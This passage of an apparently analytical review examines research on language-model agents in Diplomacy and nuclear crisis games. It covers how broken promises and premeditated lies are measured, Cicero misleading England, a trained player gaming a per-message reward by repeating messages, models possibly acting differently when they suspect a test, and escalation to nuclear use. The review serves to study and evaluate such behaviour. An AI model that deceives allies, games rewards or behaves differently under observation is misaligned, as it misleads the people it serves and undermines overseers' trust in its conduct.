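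Researchers who simulate online communities already use this kind of repetition. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran the same 30-day simulation of a technology forum 30 times, changing only the random seed, and compared the runs with 30 separate periods of a real forum. It argues that the variation between runs is worth measuring because chance events early in a run can change its later course.

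A full replication of Chan's main claims needs three prompts, which are plain reflection, Tarot and scrambled text. Chan's results suggest two predictions, that Qin wins more often with Tarot than with plain reflection and that Qi wins more often with scrambled text. Five new campaigns per prompt, each summarised as a single number, would be enough to test both. At ten games each, that is 150 games. Campaigns of five games would reduce the total to 75, only 14 more than Chan played, but would miss any effect that appears only after many games.

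The replication should also fix the prompts by keeping their text the same throughout a campaign, scrambling the Chinese as well as the English, and adding a condition in which Han gets no extra text. The campaigns for different prompts should run side by side, so that a change in the software affects all of them equally.

If the pattern holds, swapping notes between a Tarot campaign and a plain-reflection campaign would show whether the effect comes from what the players remember.

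All of this would still concern copies of one model. Another model might show no difference between campaigns, since the effect of memory varied between models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Chan considers the use of a single model the study's most important limitation and suggests repeating the experiment with others, for example using Duffy and colleagues' harness.

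## Messages and broken promises as evidence

Chan hasn't published the messages from the Warring States games. Researchers who study such messages mostly want to know how often players lie and break promises. The rate they find depends on what the researchers count as a lie, and on whether the harness saved the messages, the orders and the players' private notes.

### Four things that people call lying

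Suppose England promises that its army in Belgium will support a French attack on Burgundy, but no support comes and the attack fails. England may have meant to help and then accepted a better offer from Germany, or it may never have meant to help. It may also have tried to help but written the order incorrectly, so the engine rejected it and the army held.

England can also lie without promising anything, for example by telling France that Germany has proposed an attack on Paris when Germany has not. A researcher can check the claim against the letters England received. But models misremember, so only England's notes can suggest whether it knew the claim was false.

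| What happened | Messages | Orders | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| England makes a false statement about Germany | The letter to France and everything Germany wrote to England | Not needed | Needed to show that England knew |
| England means to help, then changes its mind | The promise and any later offers | Needed | From before the promise and after the change |
| England never means to help | The promise | Needed | From before the promise |
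| England tries to help but gets the order wrong | The promise | As England wrote them, including rejected ones | Needed to show what England meant to do |

A researcher who has only the messages and the resolved orders can see that a player broke a promise but not why. A player can break a promise by accident if it writes an illegal order, and the game engine rejected roughly one order in ten in the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues. At that rate, a player that sincerely promises two coordinated orders will break its word about 19 per cent of the time. A weak model could therefore look more treacherous than a strong one only because it writes more illegal orders. Illegal orders can also hide a betrayal, because a unit holds its position when its order to attack an ally is rejected.

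The timing of the notes also matters. After the talks end, players in the same harness write down which promises they intend to keep. If England writes then that it won't support France, the note doesn't show whether England planned this before making the promise or decided on it in the last round of messages.

A player can deceive without saying anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), a study of models playing the hidden-role game Among Us, also counts hiding information and misleading wording as deception. In Diplomacy, England could truthfully tell France that it doesn't want Burgundy while preparing its fleet to take Brest. Comparing England's promises with its orders would not reveal this deception.

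### Recording the plan, the announcement and the action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded players' private plans, announcements and actual actions separately, in games much simpler than Diplomacy. In each round, five players first write private plans that include the action they intend to take. They then announce their actions in turn, after seeing any earlier announcements. Finally, each player privately chooses its real action, which doesn't have to match its announcement. After the round, the players see what everyone did and rate how much they trust one another.

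In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the six games, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if all five order the cheap dish and $2 ahead if all order the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the other four $1.80 each. Every diner is therefore tempted to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one.

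GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each played every game only with copies of itself, in 20 separate trials of ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of announcements that players broke. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaches that the paper classes as premeditated, because the player's private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
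|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: the lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: somebody has to give up a reward, or all lose | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public Goods: everyone shares a pool, including those who paid nothing | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
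| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Across the 18 combinations, about four in five breaches were premeditated. Shi and colleagues conclude that breaking promises isn't a fixed trait of a model, and the table supports this. But they overstate the range when they write that it runs from 0 to 98.6 per cent for the same model, because the 0 is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's. Llama has the widest range of any single model, from 10 to 99 per cent.

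### Planned lies and changes of mind

Some of these breaches look more like a change of mind than a lie. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 seldom planned to break its announcements, and the paper calls the unplanned breaches impulsive. But a player that announces early hears from the others afterwards. If another player then offers to volunteer, the first no longer needs to, so it has a sensible reason to go back on its word.

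The labels can also make an honest player look dishonest. Suppose a player plans to go to the bar, hears two others say they are going, announces that it will stay at home, and does. Because its announcement differs from its plan, the paper classes it as having planned to lie and then followed its announcement. This label covers 22 per cent of Claude's choices in the El Farol Bar game, and we can't tell from the figures how many were changes of mind.

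The prompts may have encouraged planned lies. In the private stage, each player has to state what action it plans to take and, separately, what it will say in public, which suggests that the two may differ. The software shows the player this plan again when it chooses its real action. Since models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, this probably explains part of the match between plans and actions. Running the games without the planning stage would show whether models still go against their announcements as often. Shi and colleagues also warn that the plans are the models' own reports and may not reflect how they reach their choices.

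### Broken promises that help the others

Breach rates are a poor measure of harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's and Llama's players broke their announcements almost equally often, at 97 and 98 per cent. GPT-5.2's players announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and all earned $2. Llama's players announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. A Llama player who did this gave up $3.80 and saved each of the others $1.20. All five did it in nearly every round, so they earned $2.99 on average.

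Players can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its announcements in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. By the last round, its players earned almost exactly what they would have if nobody had contributed to the pool, so they seem to have become more honest mainly by announcing that they would contribute nothing. Claude's breaches fell from 100 to 8 per cent, but its earnings rose by about a fifth, so its players must have contributed more.

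Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama earned $0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 players, who earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude players it earned $0.02, while they earned $2.62 each. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. These payoffs would result if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude.

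Llama may sometimes have believed the other players' announcements. But when it played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish even when they announced the expensive one, so trust can't be the whole explanation. The result also depends on the group. When two Llama players played with three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players earned $4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 players earned $1.53 each.

### Reading promises in ordinary language

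In games where players choose announcements from a short list, software can compare each announcement with the player's action. But in a Diplomacy letter, England might write that it "would not object" to a French army in Burgundy, and somebody then has to decide whether this is a promise to stay out of France's way.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues measured how closely readers agree about which tactics a message uses, which is an easier question. Their eight tactics include discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages from games between people. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this substantial, although its own chart reserves that word for 0.8 and above. Crowd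 workers who had labelled the messages for an earlier study agreed with the researchers much less.

Models did better than the crowd when they had good instructions. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did best, with a prompt that included definitions and eight examples. When given only the question, the models were far less reliable. They recognised apologies and compliments easily but had trouble with messages that express personal thoughts.

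Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to label messages for eight tactics in about 4,000 webDiplomacy games between people. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Programs that used the tactics to predict a player's success were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

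How much a player wrote correlated at 0.83 or more with their use of each tactic. Li and colleagues adjusted for length, but two things so closely correlated are hard to separate. Players who are doing well may also write more because they have more neighbours to deal with. Still, eventual winners used the tactics more than losers with the same number of centres.

In a comparison with people, three models replied to the last message in 1,000 real negotiations. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, had the mix of tactics closest to people's. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it. Training the models on 18,420 messages from people who had gained centres brought them closer to the human mix. The retrained models didn't play any games, so it isn't known whether they negotiate better.

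The eight tactics don't include lying. A letter that tells Germany its army in Munich is safe counts as reassurance whether or not the writer attacks Munich on the next turn. The labels describe how players talk, so they can't be used to rank players by honesty. Judging whether a letter is a lie would be harder than labeling its tactic, because the judge would also have to read the orders.

### When a model says that deception is increasing

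Yan, Yu and colleagues, in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used model judges to look for changes in a player during training. They trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy with reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and is trained to do more of what earned a reward. The player earned 1 point for each centre it gained, lost 1 for each centre it lost, and earned 0.02 for each message during movement turns. They ran the training twice, with 3,200 short games each time, and the player improved in only one run.

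Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised samples of the games, and Claude Opus 4.5 suggested 14 trends from the summaries. One was that the player increasingly proposed peace or demilitarised zones just before attacking.

To test the suggestions, three model judges read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and picked the later one, once without a hint and once with the suggested trend as a hint. Only 3 of the 14 hints reliably improved their guesses. The hint that the player proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers raised their accuracy by 27 points, but chance could easily explain the gain (p = 0.65). In a similar test with 32 people, those who read that deception was increasing chose correctly 25 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without the hint.

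Training may have changed the player's honesty in ways these tests couldn't detect. Each excerpt was 250 tokens, or fewer than 200 words, usually too short to include both a promise and the attack that broke it, and each hint had only about 15 answers from people. The tests do show that a convincing description isn't enough. Three developers of the training system rated all the suggested trends without knowing their source and found those from the model-written summaries the most helpful, but these suggestions did worst in the test with model judges.

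Agreement between judges doesn't show that their answers are correct. Without hints, the three models agreed barely more than they would by chance, scoring 0.04 on a scale much like the one Li and colleagues used. With hints, they scored 0.61, but judges that have all been told what to look for tend to find the same things. The researchers could check the answers in this experiment because they knew which excerpt came later. A researcher who asks judges to look for lies needs the orders and notes to check their answers.

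Yan and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable idea. They applied it to Gemma 3 as that model read the game records. Because Gemma 3 was not the trained player, the method could find patterns in the text but couldn't reveal what the player intended. Groups of related features passed the same test in 26 of 29 cases. The groups covered behaviours such as calling oneself an emperor, dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", and asking questions to gather information.

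Giving an untrained Qwen3 model ten of these behaviours as instructions raised France's average score from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006 for this increase, but recalculating it from the paper's averages and spreads, with the ten games per version it describes, gives about 0.06.

The trained player also learned to send the same message repeatedly because each message earned a reward. It then began repeating its diary entries, which earned no reward. The repeated messages alone could have raised a count of promises per game.

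### Pledges that software can check

In the Cogplomacy league, Softmax uses formal pledges to avoid having to interpret messages. A player can pledge peace, promise to stay out of a province, or promise to support another power. If the player's orders break the pledge, the software records a "stab", the Diplomacy hobby's word for a betrayal, and marks it on the map. Checking pledges this way takes almost no effort and holds every player to the same standard.

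The software counts only the promises that players choose to formalise, so a player planning a betrayal can write a friendly letter without making a formal pledge. A player with few stabs may therefore be honest or just careful about what it pledges. It helps to divide the stabs by the number of pledges, and to report how many promises players made only in their letters. Pledges of these three kinds also leave out conditions, such as an offer of support if the other power first leaves Belgium.

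A stab doesn't show why the player broke its pledge. The league's main page ranks the entries by rating and doesn't list stab totals. Any such totals would compare prompts rather than models.

The methods could be combined. A model could read the letters and turn each promise into a pledge of this kind, which software could then check against the orders. People would check a sample of the results, including letters in which the model found no promise. The players' notes would then help separate planned betrayals from changes of mind and mistakes.

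### Does a model that betrays more deserve less trust?

A model that often betrays its allies in Diplomacy would not necessarily be a less reliable assistant. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, as the rules of poker allow bluffing, and the game of hidden roles that Patel used requires one team to lie. The prompts often encourage betrayal too. Shi and colleagues told every player that it must "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome", and the baseline prompt of Duffy and colleagues calls for aggressive expansion. A model may break more promises because it follows such instructions closely.

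Researchers can test how much a model's dishonesty depends on its instructions by changing them. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a game of production and attack with 20 players, some of whose prompts say that they are allowed to lie. A Diplomacy study could compare a prompt that doesn't mention honesty, one that allows lying, and one that tells players to keep their word. Breaking promises under the last prompt would be much better evidence of unreliability than breaking them when the prompt mentions only winning.

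Strong players also get more chances to betray because they survive longer, have more units and border more rivals. This may partly explain why, according to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, the models that did best learned to lie and betray. The table shows invented results for two models that each play 20 games. A tempting promise is one that the player could have broken to gain a centre.

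| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 400 | 100 |
| Promises broken | 60 | 30 |
| Broken promises per game | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of all promises broken | 15% | 30% |
| Tempting promises | 120 | 60 |
| Tempting promises broken | 48 | 24 |
| Share of tempting promises broken | 40% | 40% |

Model P broke twice as many promises per game as model Q, but model Q broke twice as large a share of the promises it made. When breaking a promise would benefit them, the two models did so equally often.

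Shi, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measure how often language models lie in small games when they have the opportunity. They list every combination of announcements a player could face, work out from the payoffs which lies are possible, and sort these by who would gain. For each kind of lie, they divide the number of lies the model told by the number of situations that allowed one. By this method, Llama's cheap dinners would count as altruistic lies and GPT-5.2's expensive dinners as selfish lies.

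A fixed-position test can come close to covering the situations in Diplomacy, though not all of them, if each position includes a promise to an ally and an undefended centre that the player could take from that ally. Forty such positions, with small and large powers and both loyal and treacherous allies, would show whether one model breaks its promises more often than another when the temptation is the same. The prompt could also state that the game continues for ten more years, to give the models a reason to protect their reputations.

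Breach rates seem to reflect some lasting difference between models. Claude broke the smallest share of its announcements in four of Shi and colleagues' six games, and Llama broke the largest share in five. But the game in which Claude kept every announcement was Weakest Link, where a player can only lose by breaking its word once everyone has announced full effort. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where a player can gain by letting someone else volunteer, Claude broke its announcements twice as often as GPT-5.2.

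## Comparison with human players, other rules and real conduct

How often a model keeps its promises seems to depend as much on the game as on the model, so a result from Diplomacy may not hold against human players, under different rules, or outside games. There is some evidence on each of these cases, but much of it is limited or old.

### Cicero against 82 people

Most evidence on how language models play Diplomacy against people comes from Cicero, a Meta AI agent that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described in *Science* in 2022. One part of the program chose Cicero's moves and predicted those of the other players. A language model trained on games between people then wrote messages to fit the plan.

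Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. The players were anonymous, and nobody told them that one of their opponents was a machine. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game and scored more than twice its opponents' average. It finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

A player that scores twice as much as each of the other six gets 25 per cent of the points in a game, against an equal share of 14.3. Luck still has a large effect on such a figure after 40 games. The no-press bot of 2020 had a margin of error of 3.2 points after 116 games, which would be about 5.4 points after 40. Cicero's lead of roughly 11 points over an equal share is twice that, so Cicero was very probably better than the average player in the league, but it is uncertain by how much.

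The ranking is harder to interpret. The 82 people filled 240 seats, about three each, and someone who plays only two games can top a list by luck. Cicero played 40 games, which gave its luck more chance to even out, so its rank probably understates its strength among these players. The league's games were also fast, with five minutes of talk per turn, which is hardly enough for a person to negotiate properly with six others. The result doesn't show how Cicero would do against the best players in slow games, or against people who knew it was an AI and could refuse to ally with it.

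### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta AI's website shows two people who played with Cicero discussing honesty as one of its strengths. Bakhtin and colleagues likewise described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. They designed it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning at the time.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, looked at records of Cicero's games and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England against any invasion there, and reported back to Germany once England felt safe.

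The two sides partly mean different things by honesty. Cicero kept revising its plans during talks, so it could make a promise that matched its plan at the time, then change the plan and attack. Its designers would count that promise as honest, but the player who lost a centre would not. Changes of plan explain some broken promises but fit the North Sea case poorly, because Cicero had made its arrangement with Germany before it reassured England.

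The case shows that Cicero could mislead an ally, but not how often it did, which is what the claim that it was "largely honest" depends on. Cicero is unusually well suited to a proper count because it planned its moves before writing a message. A researcher could compare each promise with the plan behind it and with the final orders.

Talk may not have been the main source of Cicero's success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents in two dozen games but was poor at deception and persuasion, and concluded that it relied on tactics.

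### No later model has taken the same test

There appears to be no published series of full-press games between people and a newer general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. All the players in the tournaments covered earlier were models. The one person in SPIN-Bench played alone, and the study of negotiation tactics compared replies rather than games.

Existing results do not establish that DipLLM is stronger than human players. DipLLM did better than a reduced version of Cicero in a mixed population of programs, while the full version of Cicero did better than people. Even doing better than the full version would not show that DipLLM could beat people, because a program can be good at beating other programs and still misjudge humans.

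### Welfare Diplomacy: paying players not to fight

In standard Diplomacy, one player's gain is soon another's loss. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the scoring. After each Winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can.

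A player with six centres and six units earns no points that year, while a player with six centres and two units earns four. Each unit therefore lowers the yearly score by one point, and each captured centre raises it by one. A player that keeps an extra army for ten years to take and hold a single centre gains nothing. But a player with few units risks tempting its neighbours to attack.

Mukobi and colleagues worked out what rational players could do on a small invented board with at least six players. Each player starts with one home centre next to an unowned centre. Every player takes the unowned centre beside them, and in an agreed year they all disband their units. If someone breaks the agreement, the others join forces and take that player's centres. With one exception, no player can then gain by being the only one to break it.

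All the players do better if they disband their units earlier. Once its units are gone, each player earns 2 points a year from its two centres, so in a ten-year game each earns 20 points if everybody disbands in the first Winter and 2 if they wait until the last. Early disarmament is harder to protect, though, because the others must be able to rearm and act together against a cheat. The exception is an agreement to disband with exactly two years left, when a player that keeps its units has time to seize several undefended centres and the others have no time to punish it.

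The experiments used six models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, with a similar harness for both sets of rules. Most games lasted ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn and five games per group. Players took fewer centres from each other under the welfare rules than under the standard rules. Most models reached high welfare by disarming together. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 scored higher than players that moved at random on a measure that combines the seven players' points by multiplying them, so one player's very low score sharply lowers the group's.

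Much of the aggression in ordinary Diplomacy therefore comes from its rules. It is hard to tell how much from captured centres alone, because players who disband units have fewer left to attack with as well as less reason to attack. Counting attacks per unit would separate these two effects. The rules don't explain all of the aggression, since the models differed from each other under the same rules.

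The peaceful players were also easy to exploit. When Mukobi and colleagues added players designed to take advantage of the others, welfare in GPT-4's games fell. A model that disarms because the others are friendly may look cooperative when it is only trusting, and researchers can't tell the difference unless they include such players.

The models in this study are several generations old, so its conclusions about GPT-4 or Claude 2.0 are only of historical interest. But the comparison between the two sets of rules is easy to repeat with current models. Hobbyists don't have decades of experience with this version, as they do with the original, so there is no base of skilled human players to compare the models with.

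### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026, the general press covered a study of language models in another territorial game. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Journalists reported in headlines that AI goes nuclear in 95 per cent of war games.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two states, Alpha and Beta, in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. State Alpha has better technology and more nuclear weapons. State Beta has the larger army and a leader described in the prompt as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. The crisis comes from one of seven scenarios, such as a dispute that allies are watching or a race for rare minerals.

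Each turn, a player assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, announces an intention and then secretly chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action has a number, hidden from the players, which the table uses to show how far each model escalated. Each model held 14 seats, counting both sides when it played itself.

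| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games with at least one such player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 and above) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 21 of 21 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 and above) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 20 of 21 |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850 and above) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 16 of 21 |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | at most 3 of 21 |

### What the 95 per cent refers to

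The paper uses the 95 per cent figure for two different things. In its overview of the results, it is the share of games in which both sides signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons, and in its discussion of the nuclear taboo, it is the share that saw tactical use. Both can be right, because 20 of the 21 games is 95 per cent. The table by model matches the first use exactly, since 41 of the 42 seats reached the signalling level, which leaves only one game where one side did not.

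The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling, but a quotation from Payne further down refers to tactical use. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* repeats both versions and wrongly attributes Gemini's 79 per cent to GPT-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the clearest statement, with a count of 20 games out of 21.

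Other accounts go wrong in ways that matter more:

- Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* turns a share of games into a share of decisions. The players made 658 choices. Payne's table of responses to nuclear use covers 28 choices at level 450 or above. It leaves out the last turn of each game, but even if every player had made such a choice then, the total would be 70, or 11 per cent.
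- Jacobs, in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, presents unintended escalation in 86 per cent of games as the models overstepping their own reasoning. It came from the software, which was built to cause accidents.
- Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. No humans played them. (Payne does cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in a different crisis, in which, on his account, models were more aggressive than national security experts.)
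- Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* calls nuclear escalation unavoidable in nearly every scenario. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario, neither went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

The 20 games may also include some in which no one used a weapon. Threats to destroy cities rank at 850 and 950, above tactical use. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. If the count includes every choice from 450 upwards, as its label suggests, a game could qualify through a threat alone.

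The accidents raise a second doubt. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear levels, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps, and a single step turns a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. Payne doesn't report how many games went from threats to strikes only by accident. He does report this for full-scale war, which happened three times, twice by accident to GPT-5.2 and once by Gemini's choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in over 95 per cent of games no model chose to attack population centres. That is also 20 games out of 21, but it leaves a very different impression.

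### What the crisis game rewards

The rules reward escalation. In each turn, the player that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins outright. A player that concedes will normally lose territory, so conceding would usually have been a mistake. Payne nonetheless finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models.

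Some prompts go further. In the first-strike scenario, each player reads that hesitation means annihilation and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival prompt mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that all options must be considered. These prompts can't explain the whole result, because Claude and Gemini also reached the level of strategic threats in the alliance scenario, which has no deadline and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. That scenario does warn players that they will lose their allies if they back down.

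In Payne's comparison of the models, as in Diplomacy, the seat a model played may have affected how it behaved. State Alpha was always the aggressor, and the models played different mixes of scenarios. Ten of Gemini's 14 seats were in games with a deadline, compared with 6 of Claude's. Payne calls Gemini a madman, partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool. But the player of State Beta is told that its leader is unpredictable, and Claude used much the same language when it played Beta. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style. He gives no escalation rates by seat, so readers can't check how much of that style came from the role.

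Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games. If the games were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76 to nearly 100 per cent, so nuclear use was certainly common in this game. The games weren't a sample of real crises, though, and Payne writes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

### When only the goal or the deadline changes

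GPT-5.2's conduct changed most with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of its 6 seats in open-ended games and in all 8 of its seats in games with a deadline. If the seats were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. But the deadlines came with different stories, including imminent attack and the overthrow of the government, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

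A smaller experiment suggests that escalation comes from the goal players are given. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

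Escalation may come from the objectives of the game. Panda and Reddie (2026, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*) instead attribute it to training text that is full of coercive strategy and has few examples of de-escalation. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each version and say they can't decide between the explanations. Both may be true, since a model might draw on training text about winning only when it has a goal.

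Outcomes vary between simulations too. In Payne's tournament every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

### Does conduct in a game carry over?

The strongest reason to doubt that behavior in games predicts real conduct is that players are playing a role. A model told to be Premier Beta, or France in 1901, may write and act as it thinks that character would, but it has a different role when it helps somebody plan a budget. People who betray friends in Diplomacy don't usually cheat them at work, and few would take the betrayal as a sign that they might.

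Diplomacy and other games also give players permission to deceive. Payne writes that his models attempted deception spontaneously, but his software asks for a public signal and a private action separately, then shows each player how often its rival's signals and actions have matched. A model could hardly miss that the two may differ. Even so, Claude and GPT-5.2 matched them about three-quarters of the time. Claude matched its signal in 84 per cent of its low-level actions but went beyond it in 60 to 70 per cent of the higher ones. This is evidence that a model has the skill to build trust and then use it, whether or not it would do so unasked.

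A further problem is that the models were trained on writing about Cold War strategy, so they may be repeating a familiar pattern. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same historical cues, so the cues can't have determined the outcome. This is a good argument that the cues don't explain everything, but they may still have affected each model in a different way.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, because a scenario with two fictional states and a menu of escalating options clearly looks like a test. It might then launch missiles freely because nobody can die, or hold back because it suspects that somebody is checking whether it is safe. None of these studies varied how much the situation looked like a test.

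By contrast, some researchers see a consistent character in each model. Payne notes that his results resemble those of his earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, in which Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Claude was flexible. That study used older models, and the resemblance is loose. Diplomacy doesn't fit the idea of a consistent character well, since the Claude models in Every's public games sought peace even when it meant losing, while Claude Sonnet 4 escalated most steadily in Payne's later study.

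The other reply is that models respond sensibly when only the stakes or the framing change. They take fewer centres when the rules reward welfare and fight harder when time is running out, so they are doing more than repeating remembered text. But the same evidence weakens any prediction about real conduct, because a model that behaves so differently when the goal or deadline changes within a game may change again outside it.

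### What evidence of transfer would look like

Researchers could directly test whether promise-breaking in Diplomacy predicts conduct at work. They would measure how often each of 20 models breaks a promise when tempted to in fixed Diplomacy positions. They would then give the same models ordinary work in which breaking a promise would be advantageous, such as agreeing delivery dates with several suppliers on behalf of a company, with instructions to deal honestly. The game would have some predictive value if the models that break the most promises in it also break the most at work. With 20 models, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be chance, and with 10 the threshold is about 0.63. The models should be of similar ability, or the researchers may only find that weak models make more mistakes in both settings.

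Changes that affect a model's behavior in games should affect it in other tasks too. If a deadline makes GPT-5.2 more aggressive when it plays a head of state, researchers could add a deadline to a price negotiation and see whether the model begins to bluff. They could also run each task in two versions, one that looks like an exercise and one that looks like real work. Any difference between the results would show how much the model's behavior depends on whether a task seems real.

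The easiest gap to fill in the nuclear games is the lack of controlled versions. League and Dawson's games, unlike Payne's, had no assigned goal and no menu of moves. Testing every combination of these two features would take four versions. If nuclear use fell from 95 per cent to about 20 per cent when the goal was removed, ten games of each version, 40 in total, would be enough to detect the drop.

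People could then play the same scenarios, which would provide the comparison that Import AI assumed already existed. Payne also thinks such simulations should be used only if they are calibrated against human reasoning. But people and models would still be playing a game. League and Dawson point out that games give people a strong bias towards action too, so people who launch missiles in a game may be as poor a guide to a real crisis as the models are.
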